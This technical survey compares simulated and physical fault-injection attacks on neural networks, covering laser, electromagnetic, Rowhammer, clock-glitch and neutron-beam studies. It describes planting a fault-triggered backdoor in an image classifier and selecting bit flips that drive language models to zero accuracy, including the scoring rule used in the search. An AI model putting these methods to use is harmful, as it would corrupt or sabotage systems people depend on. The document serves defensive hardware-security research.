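Both shares are higher than the 40% that Dumont and colleagues cited for this attack. Hommes and colleagues attribute "five to 15 faults" to the attack, but those numbers are the simulation's two settings, not a count from the chip. The simulation assumes that up to 15 laser shots all succeed within one inference, and the experiment did not test this.

The paper also describes an attack on softmax that would force a chosen answer by flipping one bit of a score, turning 2.43 into 622.08. This attack was only calculated, and the physical shots at softmax never produced a valid output. Hou, Breier and colleagues (2019) later tested the same four functions with a laser and compared several attack strategies in *Experimental Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Resistance Against Fault Injection Attacks*.

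### The same skips in simulation and on a chip

Gaine and colleagues ran a complete trained network on a chip and compared simulated instruction skips with real ones at the same points in the program. They caused the physical faults with electromagnetic pulses and with a laser. They used a 32-bit Cortex-M4 microcontroller and an 8-bit version of their clothes classifier. Without faults, the network correctly classified 77 of the 100 images they chose.

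The first target was the loop that applies the 32 filters (small grids of weights) of the first convolutional layer. If the processor skips the instruction that jumps back to the start of the loop, it never applies the remaining filters. In the simulation, exiting the loop at the 17th filter had little effect, but exiting much earlier ruined the network.

Electromagnetic pulses produced almost the same curve. Some pulses missed, which left accuracy a few percentage points above the prediction. At filters 14 and 19, the pulses crashed the board, and accuracy dropped well below the prediction. The researchers fired the laser only at the first filter, because they found it very hard to time the shot for a chosen filter. Accuracy fell to 10%, as predicted.

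When the loop ended at one of the first filters, the chip gave the same answer as for the previous image, because that image's results were still in its working memory. With ten equally common classes, repeating the last answer is right about 10% of the time, so it looks like random guessing if only accuracy is measured. An identity-checking system with this fault might accept an unauthorised person straight after an authorised one. A changed weight could not have this effect, because the output would still depend only on the current image. Clearing the working memory between inferences prevents the chip from repeating the previous answer.

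The second target was the instruction that stores a neuron's bias in the first fully connected layer. In the simulation, the fault replaced the bias with a memory address, which is a much larger number. The table shows the network's accuracy after a fault in each of the first four neurons.

| Neuron | Simulation | Laser | Electromagnetic pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Second | 26% | 26% | 37% |
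| Third | 40% | 41% | 56% |
| Fourth | 28% | 28% | 35% |

The laser results are all within one percentage point of the simulation. The pulses changed the biases to different values and did up to 16 points less damage. But with all three methods, a fault in the first neuron made the network classify about half of the images as "T-shirt". This resembles the single bias attack that Liu, Wei and colleagues proposed in software in 2017, although here a faulty instruction changed the bias.

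For ReLU, Gaine and colleagues simulated both the fault from DeepLaser, which forces a neuron's output to zero, and the opposite fault, which lets negative values through. The second did more harm, so they tested it on the chip. Accuracy was 74% in the simulation and with the laser, but 61% with electromagnetic pulses. The pulses had also forced some positive outputs to zero. Forced zeros did less harm in the simulation, so they may not explain the whole difference. The researchers conclude that simulation can predict most behaviour but that "experimental studies are compulsory" for complex faults.

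The instruction skip was an accurate fault model for the laser in every case the researchers tested. It modeled the effects of electromagnetic pulses well in the convolution loop but poorly in the bias and ReLU. The program helped by sending a signal that let the researchers time each shot.

Some of the paper's most striking results come only from simulation. With CMSIS-NN, a faster library from the chip designer ARM, one skip made the network classify 98 of 100 images as "T-shirt". Leaving out one well-chosen filter cut accuracy by up to 20%.

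### Measuring the fault before designing the attack

Gaine and colleagues started with an instruction they wanted the chip to skip, while Hommes and colleagues first recorded how faults changed the data, then built a network that would react to one of those changes. Hommes and colleagues also used Cortex-M4 chips, with small 8-bit networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

The researchers first studied the copying of the input image in memory. For each pixel, a load instruction fetches the value into a register (a small store inside the processor), and a store instruction writes it to its new place. In one example, the register held 54 from the previous pixel, and the load should have replaced it with 73. After an electromagnetic pulse, the register held 0. A skipped load would have left 54, so a simulation based on instruction skips would have given the wrong value.

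A pulse between the load and the store had a stranger effect. The researchers had filled this gap with instructions that do nothing, and the pixel became 191, the first byte of the code for such an instruction. When they put a different instruction among them, the pixel usually became the last byte of a memory address. These values are predictable, but few people would think to include them in a simulation.

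In the second convolutional layer, they found a pulse that changed one output value to 127, the largest signed 8-bit number, and left the others unchanged. To find the cause, they copied the chip's state into an emulator, a program that imitates the processor, and skipped one instruction at a time. Skipping one particular multiply-and-add instruction gave 127, while skipping its neighbours gave other results. The instruction-skip model therefore describes this fault correctly, although it does not correctly describe the fault in the load on the same type of processor.

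The researchers then used the measured change as the trigger for a backdoor. The attacker plants this backdoor before the owner installs the network, and the fault activates it, whereas in TBT and OneFlip the fault plants the backdoor and a pattern in the image activates it. During training, the researchers set the chosen value to the trigger value in a tenth of the examples and labelled those examples as class 7. They also made a version of the backdoor without training, by editing the finished weights.

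The fault success rate in the table is the share of attempts that produced the intended change, with crashes counted as failures.

| Where the fault struck | Task | Fault success, electromagnetic pulse | Fault success, voltage glitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the image | Digits | 34.3% | 32.2% |
| First convolutional layer | Digits | 20.2% | 99.9% |
| Second convolutional layer | Digits | 17.8% | 100% |
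| Multiply-and-add instruction in the second layer | Digits | 13.0% | not reported |
| Second convolutional layer | CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 100% |

The network gave the attacker's answer every time the intended fault occurred, so the paper reports an attack success rate of 100% in every row. That rate excludes attempts in which the intended fault did not occur. A single pulse aimed at the CIFAR-10 network works only about one time in 17.

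The voltage glitches almost always worked on the convolutional layers, whereas Liu and colleagues had quoted a success rate of 1.4% for glitches. How the methods rank by reliability evidently depends on the target.

An attacker can make up for a low rate by trying again. For the multiply-and-add instruction, the first success came after a median of six attempts, and within ten attempts in 76% of cases. If each attempt has an independent 13% chance, the expected share within ten is

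1 − (1 − 0.13)^10 = 75%

The close match suggests that the failures are random. The rate was also stable across 100 images, each tested more than 800 times. For the CIFAR-10 network, the same formula gives 45%. But repeated attempts only work if the device processes the same scene several times, and a car's camera may have only a moment to classify a road sign.

Because the researchers measured the fault first, they could claim that a pulse can put the value 127 in the place where the network learned to react to it. A simulation alone would have shown only that a network can learn that reaction. The main open question was how often the chip would produce the value, and they measured that separately from the network's response. ROBBIN has a similar advantage because it starts from a flip profile.

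Starting from measurements also reveals faults that would seem harmless in a study of accuracy alone, such as the single changed value, which does not affect the accuracy of an ordinary network.

The claim is also narrower because it applies to one compiled program on one type of chip. A new compiler version could move the instruction or change the resulting value, and the attacker would then have to measure again. Hommes and colleagues assume that the attacker can practise on an identical board. Like Gaine and colleagues, they added timing signals to the program. They also saw faults that changed several bytes at once but did not try to use them.

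Four standard backdoor detectors mostly missed the attack on the second convolutional layer, probably because they look for triggers in the input. One caught it in the digit network, and none did in the CIFAR-10 network.

Checking the calculation itself worked better. The researchers protected the copying step by running it twice, adding and then removing different random numbers each time, and comparing the results. In 500 attempts, no pulse produced the intended fault undetected, and 21.4% set off the alarm. Protecting the multiply-and-add instruction the same way takes ten instructions instead of one. In a simulation, eight pairs of skipped instructions still got past that protection.

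### Vulnerable bits in compiled code

A program's code is stored as bits, just like the weights, so bit flips can change it too. In *One Flip Away from Chaos*, Gongye and Fei flipped the roughly 47,000 bits in a compiled digit classifier's 5.8-kilobyte file, one at a time. They simulated the faults but observed their effects by running every altered file on a real accelerator chip.

Flipping a single bit caused a crash, a frozen system or a severe loss of accuracy for only 0.33% of the bits in the weights and biases (about 15 bits), but for between 22% and 35% of the bits in the code for the network's three layers. Testing only the weights would have made this network look almost immune to single flips.

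In larger networks, code makes up a tiny fraction of the bits. A full-precision ResNet-50 has about 750 million bits of weights, while its compiled code can have as few as 269,000 bits. A random fault would therefore nearly always hit a weight, but an attacker who can choose the bit can target the code instead.

In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2025), Chen, Liu and colleagues searched the code of 16 compiled networks for vulnerable bits. The networks came from two compilers, TVM and Glow, which turn a trained network into a program for an ordinary processor. They counted a bit as vulnerable if flipping it alone reduced a classifier to guessing without crashing the program. For the one image generator, the flip had to change or spoil most of the pictures.

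About 2% of the code bits were vulnerable. The paper gives an average of 16,599 per program, although the figures in its table average about 16,800. Quantisation offered little protection to the code, although it had eliminated vulnerable single flips in the weights of Hong and colleagues' digit network. The quantised ResNet-50 had 15,846 vulnerable code bits, compared with 8,091 in the full-precision version, because its code was more than twice as long.

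Chen and colleagues examined 60 of these flips by hand to see why they do so much harm. Some changed a comparison, which made the program skip a whole layer. Others made the program write its results two bytes away from the correct place. When it later read them back, it combined half of one number with half of the next. In one example, this turned a value near 0.7 into about 169 million. Defences that check only the weights cannot detect such faults.

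The attacker in this study knows the network's design but not its weights. The researchers therefore trained ten networks of the same design on random noise, compiled them and looked for bits vulnerable in all ten. About 70% of these bits were also vulnerable in the target network, compared with 2% of bits chosen at random.

All the counts so far come from editing files. The Rowhammer tests covered nine of the 16 programs, with five attacks on each, using one Samsung DDR4 module. (The paper also says in one place that the hardware tests covered every program, but its results list only these nine.)

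| Network | Task | Compiler | Average flips | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | TVM | 1.4 | 87.2% | 10.0% |
| GoogLeNet | CIFAR-10 | TVM | 1.4 | 84.8% | 10.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | CIFAR-10 | TVM | 1.0 | 80.0% | 11.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | Digits | TVM | 1.2 | 99.1% | 11.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | Clothes | TVM | 1.2 | 92.5% | 10.6% |
| ResNet-50, quantised | CIFAR-10 | TVM | 1.6 | 86.9% | 9.6% |
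| GoogLeNet, quantised | CIFAR-10 | TVM | 1.4 | 84.6% | 11.2% |
| DenseNet-121, quantised | CIFAR-10 | TVM | 1.6 | 78.5% | 10.2% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | Glow | 1.4 | 78.8% | 10.0% |

These averages add up to about 61 flips in real memory, compared with almost 270,000 vulnerable bits found through file edits. The sample is tiny, but it agrees well with the simulation. If each chosen bit has a 70% chance of working, an attack should need 1.43 flips on average and succeed within three flips 97% of the time. The measured figures were 1.4 flips and 95.6%.

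None of the 45 attacks crashed the program, perhaps partly because the memory module had few flippable bits. The researchers found 17,366 in the 256 megabytes they mapped, or about one for every four pages, so collateral flips in the targeted page should have been rare. They would be more common on a module like the Samsung one in Roy and colleagues' tests, where 60.9% of pages were vulnerable. A collateral flip in code could crash the program, whereas one in an 8-bit weight usually does little.

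An attacker may not need to know the network's design. *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced FrameFlip, an attack that flips one bit in OpenBLAS, a mathematics library that many machine-learning programs share. The flip reverses a decision in the code for multiplying matrices, so it affects any network that uses that code. The researchers found suitable bits by recompiling the library with one decision reversed at a time, then carried out the attack with Rowhammer on a DDR4 module. It reduced the ImageNet accuracy of VGG-16, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 from 71–77% to zero.

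Code faults can also do harm without causing wrong answers. In *JITterFlip*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Rowhammer to flip single bits in the code that controls how a language model's calculations reach the graphics processor. Some flips turned the output into gibberish. Others left the output unchanged but made the model take 97 to 125 times as long to respond, which an accuracy test would not detect.

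## Accelerator chips tested in software and in hardware

An accelerator is fast because its many small arithmetic units work at the same time. It reuses those units for every layer of every network it runs. The deep-learning processing unit (DPU), AMD's ready-made accelerator for its FPGAs, can carry out 4,096 operations per clock cycle, half of them multiplications. ResNet-50 needs about four billion multiplications per image, so each multiplier performs roughly two million of them. One broken multiplier can therefore cause errors anywhere in the network, whereas a software test usually changes one weight.

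### One faulty multiplier

Suppose a chip has four multipliers and calculates the scores of four classes, one class per clock cycle. The inputs are 2, 1, 3 and 2, and the third multiplier always handles the third input. A fault holds the bit worth 64 in that multiplier's output at 1. This adds 64 to a small positive product but doesn't change a small negative one, whose bit is already 1 in two's complement.

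| Class | Weights | Products | Correct score | Score with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 2, −1, 3 | 8, 2, −3, 6 | 13 | 13 |
| B | 1, 2, 2, 0 | 2, 2, 6, 0 | 10 | 74 |
| C | −2, 1, 1, 1 | −4, 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 66 |
| D | 1, −1, −2, 2 | 2, −1, −6, 4 | −1 | −1 |

The fault changes two of the four scores, and the chip outputs B instead of A. A software test that flipped the bit worth 64 in B's third weight would raise B's score to 202 and leave the other three unchanged.

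Errors in buffers, the small memories that hold data next to the multipliers, spread in the same way. If the same bit flips in the buffer that holds the third input, the input becomes 67 instead of 3, and all four scores change, to −51, 138, 66 and −129. Software can imitate this by changing a neuron's output instead of a weight. But if the multiplier fails for only one cycle, it spoils at most one product, fewer than a wrong weight spoils in a convolutional layer.

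In *A Survey on Impact of Transient Faults on BNN Inference Accelerators*, Khoshavi, Broyles and Bi (2020) flipped bits in the buffers of an FPGA accelerator while it was classifying images. Their networks stored each weight in one or two bits. In a one-bit network for CIFAR-10, 100 flips in the weights changed average accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points, while 100 flips in the stored outputs of neurons lowered it by 5.3. In a one-bit network for classifying digits, 100 flips in the neurons' outputs lowered accuracy by about five points on average, but the worst drop they report for that network is 76.7%.

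### Fourteen networks on one accelerator

*On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems* (Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues, 2025) directly compared tests in software and in hardware. The team, from the Politecnico di Torino, used 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, including six ResNets, three MobileNets, VGG16 and VGG19. They subjected each network to three series of 5,000 faults and had it classify the same 500 images after each fault.

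In the hardware series, the networks ran on a DPU on a real FPGA board. An FPGA has a configuration memory whose bits determine how its circuits are wired. The researchers emulated faults by using a program to flip one bit at a time in the part of this memory that defines the DPU. Each flip changed the circuit until they reloaded the configuration. The two software series ran on an ordinary workstation. One flipped a random bit in a weight, and the other held one bit of a layer's output at 1.

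| Effect of the fault | Hardware | Weights in software | Layer outputs in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.07% | 0.13% | 22.76% |
| Scores changed but no answers | 0.28% | 50.14% | 58.02% |
| Up to 10% of answers changed | 5.92% | 24.51% | 12.68% |
| More than 10% of answers changed | 6.61% | 25.22% | 6.54% |
| Crash or hang | 1.12% | 0% | 0% |

Buccellato and colleagues conclude that software tests tend to underestimate the impact of faults. The table supports this only for faults that had some effect. Among these, 98% of the hardware faults changed answers or stopped the device, compared with 50% of the software faults in weights and 25% of those in layer outputs. Among all faults, hardware faults did so least often, at 13.7%, compared with 49.7% for weights and 19.2% for layer outputs.

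Both ways of counting are valid. Many configuration bits don't control any active part of the circuit, so flipping them has no effect, whereas every weight is used in the calculation. An engineer estimating how often a satellite's classifier will fail has to include the harmless bits, but an attacker who can choose which bit to flip would avoid them.

The number format also distorts the comparison. The board ran 8-bit networks, while the workstation ran 32-bit floating-point ones. The researchers counted any shift in a score as an effect, and 8-bit arithmetic rounds away most of the tiny shifts that show up in floating point. This probably explains much of the difference between 0.13% and 86.07% in the first row.

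The 25.22% for weights is also surprisingly high. Hong and colleagues found that about half of the weights in floating-point networks were vulnerable to a single flip. If each of those weights has only one vulnerable bit out of 32, a random flip should do serious damage less than 2% of the time. The new study seems to have picked a layer first and then a number within it, so numbers in small sets, such as biases, were chosen far more often than they would have been if every number were equally likely. That may explain part of the difference.

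The software and hardware results differ most in how much robustness depends on the network. In software, the results varied greatly among the 14 networks, so a designer could have ranked them and chosen the most robust. On the board, all 14 showed nearly the same mix of mild, severe and fatal effects, so there was little basis for ranking them. (The paper shows the individual networks only in charts, without exact figures.) Buccellato and colleagues infer that the effects of hardware faults are largely independent of the network. This makes sense if the faults break units that all the networks share, and every network received the same 5,000 hardware faults. But converting all the networks to eight bits may also have made them more alike, and testing the 8-bit versions in software would have shown how much.

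The location of the fault in the circuit affected the results more than the choice of network did. Faults in the wiring between components changed more than 10% of answers in 13.2% of cases, compared with 3.3% for faults in lookup tables, the blocks that perform the FPGA's logic. The crash figures are less reliable because the overall rate, 1.12%, is higher than the rate for any type of component, which is at most 0.7%.

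This more realistic testing added less time than most hardware tests do. Each fault took about 10.5 seconds on the board, compared with 2.8 seconds in software, and nearly all of the board time went to reloading the configuration. The researchers also leave open the possibility that software tests are good enough for faults that only affect data. That would include faults that Rowhammer causes in weights stored in main memory, but not faults in the accelerator's own circuits.

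Radiation tests of the same accelerator suggest that fault studies should examine its circuits. *Evaluation of Xilinx Deep Learning Processing Unit under Neutron Irradiation* (2022) found that error correction protected the processor's caches well, and that the programmable logic holding the DPU was the most vulnerable part. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) describes another beam test of a DPU, which produced both crashes and wrong numbers. The same paper cites a neutron test in which running Linux on a chip made it stop working more often without a comparable change in the rate of silent errors, an effect that a test of the network alone would also miss.

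### Graphics processors in a neutron beam

Neutrons from cosmic rays occasionally cause errors in ordinary electronics. A laboratory beam speeds this up about a hundred million times and, unlike a fault-injection program, reaches every part of the chip. In *Demystifying GPU Reliability*, Fernandes dos Santos, Hari and colleagues (2021) used such beams to check whether simulation could predict the error rates of 15 programs on Nvidia graphics processors, including the object-detection networks YOLOv2 and YOLOv3. The 1,224 hours in the beam corresponded to more than 13 million years of natural exposure.

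Their prediction for each program was

predicted error rate = φ × Σ (f × p × r)

where the sum runs over the types of instruction. f is how much the program uses that type, r is how often a neutron upsets it, p is the chance that the upset reaches the program's output, and φ reflects how busy the chip is. When the memory's error correction was off, they added a similar term for memory. Simulation supplied only p. They measured r in the beam with small test programs, so this was a more favourable test of simulation than a purely simulated prediction would have been.

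For silent errors, in which the program finishes but gives a wrong result, most predictions were within a factor of five of the measured rate. Of 38 predictions, 25 were too low. The reported averages look better than the individual results because overestimates count as negative and partly cancel the underestimates. On the K40c, the older of the two main processors, with error correction off, the measured rate was 12 times the prediction for YOLOv2 but one-seventh of the prediction for YOLOv3. The predicted ratio between the two networks' error rates was therefore wrong by a factor of 84. The tools couldn't inject faults into Nvidia's own libraries on the K40c, so the researchers used values of p from a newer processor, which may explain some of this error.

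The predicted crash rates were far too low. On the K40c, the measured rate was 120 times the prediction with error correction off and 629 times with it on. On the newer V100, it was 60 times the prediction with error correction off and 46,700 times with it on. The researchers had expected a large underestimate, because most crashes start in parts that the simulation can't reach, such as the scheduler that hands out work. Error correction makes crashes more common because it stops the program when it finds an error it can't repair.

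In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) looked for a simulated fault that would behave like a real one. They ran matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks, on a chip in a neutron beam. A single neutron usually corrupted several numbers in the result, often a whole rectangular block, whereas a simulated bit flip in one instruction's output always corrupted exactly one number.

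The blocks arise because Nvidia's processors execute instructions in groups of 32 threads. A fault in the control logic that a group shares can corrupt the results of all 32. The researchers therefore added two faults to their simulator, one that gives all the threads in a group random values and one that gives them zeros. With the random-value fault, most of the corrupted results were blocks.

They tested these faults on YOLOv3, along with single bit flips and single random values. The table shows the share of silent errors that changed the objects the network detected. The simulated figures are calculated from the ratios in the paper.

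| Number format | Neutron beam | Mix of four simulated faults | Single bit flips only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 27% | 27% | 3% |
| 16-bit | 21% | 24% | 7% |

Single bit flips thus gave too low a figure. According to the paper, it was below the figure from the mix by a factor of 8.66 in the 32-bit format and 3.53 in the 16-bit format. Compared with the beam result, the 16-bit figure was too low by a factor of about three.

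The close match between the mix of faults and the beam is less convincing than it looks, because the researchers injected equal numbers of each fault, although nothing suggests that neutrons cause the four types equally often. They also ran the simulation on images for which the beam had already caused wrong detections, and those images may be unusually sensitive. This choice of images strengthens the case against single bit flips, however, since the flips did little even on them.

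Error-correcting memory repairs stored bits but not faulty calculations, so it didn't eliminate silent errors. It cut them by a factor of about ten in matrix multiplication, but by only 14% to 22% in three networks on the K40c. Many of the errors it removed would have been harmless to the network.

A full circuit simulation would reproduce shared faults without guesswork about blocks and groups, but it would take an estimated 480,000 hours, or 55 years, to test one type of matrix multiplication. Tools that approximate circuit faults in software are faster but need checking on each design. Tonetto and colleagues note that researchers had validated one such tool, FIdelity, on accelerators resembling Nvidia's NVDLA but not on the grids of multipliers that many other accelerators use.

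### What carries over from accidents to attacks

The Turin study and the beam tests concern accidental faults, so their error rates are almost no use for estimating how often an attack would succeed. A neutron strikes at a random place and time, and the beam experiments were set up to produce fewer than one error per thousand runs. An attacker can choose the moment, cause thousands of faults during one inference and repeat the attempt until it works.

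Multiplying the damage in simulated bit-flip attacks by 8.66 would also be a mistake, because that factor applies to random bit flips and attackers choose theirs carefully.

A disturbed scheduler or multiplier corrupts many values whether a neutron or an attacker disturbed it, and a simulation that only changes weights leaves out this effect. The warning about crashes also applies to attacks that disturb a whole chip. In the pulse tests by Bhasin and colleagues, system errors were more common than wrong answers even at the best settings they found.

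*Combined Software and Hardware Fault Injection Vulnerability Detection*, by Given-Wilson, Jafri and Legay, did use deliberate faults, though without a neural network, and found that simulation erred in the other direction. The researchers simulated faults in a short microcontroller program, then fired electromagnetic pulses at the real chip. The attacker's aim was to make the program return a value it should never return. The simulation flagged many weak points that the pulses could not exploit, but it missed none that they could. No single fault model matched the pulses' effects. The researchers recommend using simulation to choose where to aim the pulses, which in their case reduced the number of hardware trials from tens or hundreds of thousands to 210.

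### Deliberate timing faults on FPGAs

Timing faults are a natural way to attack an accelerator because its multipliers often run at twice the clock speed of the surrounding circuits, which leaves little spare time in each cycle. In *Imperceptible misclassification attack on deep learning accelerator by glitch injection*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2020) briefly disturbed the clock of an FPGA accelerator while it ran nine ImageNet classifiers. When they knew nothing about the networks, disturbing 10% of the clock cycles made eight of the nine misclassify more than 98% of images. When they knew the details of ResNet-50 and the input images, disturbing at most 1.7% of cycles made it misclassify every test image.

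The glitches corrupted calculations in the convolutional layers but did not change the weights, so a checksum of the weights would not detect the attack while it was happening or afterward.

In *DeepStrike*, Luo, Gongye and colleagues (2021) considered a cloud service in which two customers share one FPGA. The customers' circuits are separate but draw on the same power supply. The attacker's circuit suddenly uses a lot of power, which lowers the voltage and makes the victim's multipliers too slow to finish on time. The attacker needs no access to the clock, and can tell which layer the victim is running by watching small changes in the voltage.

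The attack targeted an 8-bit LeNet-5 that recognised handwritten digits with 96.17% accuracy. The second convolutional layer was the most sensitive. Hitting it with 4,500 power drops during an inference lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, to about 82%. The same number of drops at random times did much less damage. The loss was modest compared with that in the clock-glitch attack, although digits are an easy task. LeNet-5 also used the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps a neuron's output between −1 and 1, so one wrong sum could not send a huge number into the next layer.

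Luo and colleagues criticise earlier research for relying on simulation. They say the Fault Sneaking Attack of 2019, for example, which changes a network's parameters, "may not be applicable to real FPGA DNN implementations". Gongye, who co-wrote that paper, was also a lead author of DeepStrike. Luo and colleagues also object that most attacks, including the clock-glitch attack, require full knowledge of the network. This seems unfair to the clock-glitch attack, which achieved its 98% result without such knowledge.

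Nobody simulated the DeepStrike attack for comparison, so it does not prove the point about simulation. Better evidence comes from a separate test in which Luo and colleagues fed 10,000 random inputs to the multipliers and recorded the errors. Some errors were random values. Others were the correct answer to the previous calculation, because the new one had not finished in time. In the earlier example, the third multiplier would give −3, left over from class A, instead of 6 for class B. B's score would fall from 10 to 1 even though no weight had changed. A simulator could easily include this fault, but only if the researcher already knew that it occurs.

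The most damaging glitches are very short. In *Derailed*, Ordoñez and Yang attacked a DPU running 8-bit versions of ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 and InceptionV1 on the same model of board as the Turin study. A single two-cycle clock glitch at the most damaging moment reduced accuracy on 300 ImageNet images to 10%, 15% and 20% respectively. ResNet-50 takes about 4.3 million cycles per inference on this accelerator, so disturbing 10% of them, as in the 2020 clock-glitch attack, would mean disturbing about 430,000.

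Glitches did the most damage near the end, when the accelerator calculates the class scores in the last, fully connected layer. It works through the thousand classes in order, up to 16 at a time, and a glitch can push some of the scores in a group far above the rest. An attacker can therefore time the glitch to choose the group, but not the exact class. With slightly longer glitches and 30,000 images, ResNet-50 output a class from the intended group for 93% of images, MobileNetV2 for 92% and InceptionV1 for 81%.

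DeepStrike found that the first fully connected layer in its network was less sensitive to faults than a convolutional layer, which seems to contradict this. But that layer was not the network's last, so later calculations could still dilute its errors. *Precision Strike* (Malik, Aydin and Aysu, 2025) targeted an even later step, using one clock glitch to disturb the selection of the largest score. That step has no weights, so a simulation that only changes weights cannot represent the attack.

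An average over random faults would have made this accelerator look fairly safe. In the Turin tests on the same kind of accelerator, 86% of random faults had no effect and fewer than 7% changed more than a tenth of the answers. Ordoñez and Yang also cite an attack that lowered the voltage of an FPGA's memory and caused many bit flips, but reduced accuracy by only 4.92% because the flips were random.

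However, the FPGA attacks had favourable conditions. Ordoñez and Yang built the glitch circuit into the same chip as the accelerator, and the accelerator sent the circuit a signal at the start of each inference. In the shared cloud that Luo and colleagues describe, customers have separate clocks, so an attacker would have to cause timing errors through the power supply. Luo and colleagues tested that method on a small development board set up to imitate a cloud service, and left commercial cloud services for later work.

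## Graphics processors and language models

Large language models usually run on graphics cards with their own memory. Workstation cards mostly use GDDR, while many data-centre cards use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). BridgeHammer could affect a graphics processor only because the processor shared the computer's main memory. Until 2025, nobody had shown that Rowhammer could flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card, although researchers were already simulating flips in language models with billions of weights.

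### Simulated attacks with one to three flips

Flipping a single bit can disable a language model, according to simulations by Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) in *SBFA*. They attacked seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. They tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and SST-2, in which models classify sentences as positive or negative. The weights were either eight-bit integers or bfloat16 numbers, a 16-bit format with as many exponent bits as the standard 32-bit floating-point format.

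With 16-bit weights, one bit flip cut accuracy to zero in all 14 combinations of model and test. In the eight-bit models, one flip in an integer weight was enough in 11 of the 14 cases. The others took three to seven flips, and Gemma 3 12B still scored 43% on SST-2 after seven. When the search also covered the small sets of numbers that stay in 16-bit format, one flip always pushed accuracy below guessing.

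The search leaves out any flip that would take a weight beyond the existing range of its layer, since an enormous weight can produce invalid numbers and stop the program. It ranks the remaining weights by

score = |gradient of the loss| × largest change one flip can make within the layer's range

Suppose a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, and one of them is 0.5 in the ordinary 16-bit format. Flipping its top exponent bit would give 32,768, which the rule forbids. The largest permitted change comes from flipping the sign bit, which gives −0.5.

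The search then tries the 100 best candidate bits one at a time. In the 16-bit models, between 7 and 62 of these could each ruin the model alone, and there may be more among the untried bits. The whole process took 12 minutes for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 18 minutes for one with 14 billion.

Guessing would get about a quarter of the MMLU questions right, so the damaged models that scored zero had probably stopped answering in the required form. Guo and colleagues counted an answer only if it matched the reference exactly. Flips chosen with MMLU also cut two models to zero on a mathematics test. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, the same flips reduced Llama 3.1 8B from 79% to 32% and Qwen3-8B from 83% to 41%. Both reduced scores are above guessing, so the models kept some ability to answer the questions.

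The published figures are the best of three searches, each scored on only 100 questions. This matters little when accuracy falls from 77% to zero. A bigger limitation is that the paper tests the flips only in software, though it cites Rowhammer as the way to produce them in hardware.

An earlier attack, *AttentionBreaker* (Das and colleagues, 2025), needed three bit flips to reduce the MMLU score of an eight-bit Llama 3 8B from 67.3% to zero. The model's perplexity on ordinary text rose by a factor of 100,000, which means that the typical probability it gave to the correct next word (or part of a word) fell to a hundred-thousandth of its former value. *SilentStriker* (2025) points out that such a model writes gibberish, so its owner would soon notice the attack. The abstract of *AttentionBreaker* reports no flips in real memory, and neither do the descriptions of the attack in *SilentStriker*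 and *SBFA*.

The search that Rakin and colleagues designed for image classifiers in 2019 does about as well. Guo and colleagues ran their own version of it on the same Llama model, and three bit flips again reduced the model's MMLU score to zero.

The attack in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2026) needs no test data. It reverses the signs of a few weights, chosen mainly by size and position in the network. One target was Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its many parts, called experts. Two sign flips in two different experts cut its accuracy from 78% to zero, although this design might be expected to contain the damage.

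Galil and colleagues assume that the attacker can already write to the stored weights. They list Rowhammer among several ways to get that access, but rely on other researchers' work for all of them. They also argue that hardware attacks tend to flip the same bit position at many addresses, which would suit an attack on sign bits. The measured flip profiles give little support for that claim, because vulnerable cells are scattered and differ from module to module.

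Which bits are flipped matters far more than how many. In many of the image classifiers that Galil and colleagues tested, even 100,000 random sign flips did not consistently reduce accuracy. *Invisible Hands* (2025) likewise reports that random corruption does not disrupt language models. These attacks therefore depend on hardware that can flip particular bits.

### A physical test without the weights

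The attack that Abumandour and colleagues published in November 2026 is much less demanding. The attacker does not need to know the weights and can use almost any bit flip in the small sets of numbers kept at higher precision. In a language model, these are mainly the normalisation weights, which keep the values passing between layers at a suitable scale.

The sensitive numbers make up less than 0.04% of the stored bits in the four language models tested, so random flips nearly always miss them. In simulation, 64 flips spread over the whole model reduced it to guessing in at most 12.5% of runs. When all the flips fell in the sensitive numbers, at least 81.5% of runs succeeded within 64 flips. The hardest model to disrupt, Qwen2.5-1.5B, took a median of 24 flips in the successful runs. Storing the other weights in about six or four bits instead of eight did not protect Llama 3.2 3B, on which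 96% of runs succeeded.

Abumandour and colleagues then used Rowhammer on an Intel server with two Samsung DDR4 modules. The table compares their hardware results with the simulated attacks. All accuracies are for MMLU except Qwen3-30B's.

| Study | Model | Flips | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Flips made in hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, 16-bit | 1 | 77% | 0% | None |
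| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, 16-bit | 1 | 68% | 0% | None |
| Das and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, 8-bit | 3 | 67.3% | 0% | None reported |
| Galil and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 2 | 78% | 0% | None reported |
| Abumandour and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | about 129 | 62.2% | 25.0% | All |
| Abumandour and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, 8-bit | about 125 | 56.5% | 25.0% | All |
| Abumandour and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 8-bit | about 130 | 60.4% | 25.0% | All |
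| Abumandour and colleagues | Phi-4-Mini, 8-bit | about 130 | 63.3% | 25.0% | All |

The hardware figures are averages for flips and medians for accuracy. None of the language models crashed. Their normalisation weights fill whole memory pages, so most stray flips landed in other normalisation weights instead of in data the program needed to keep running.

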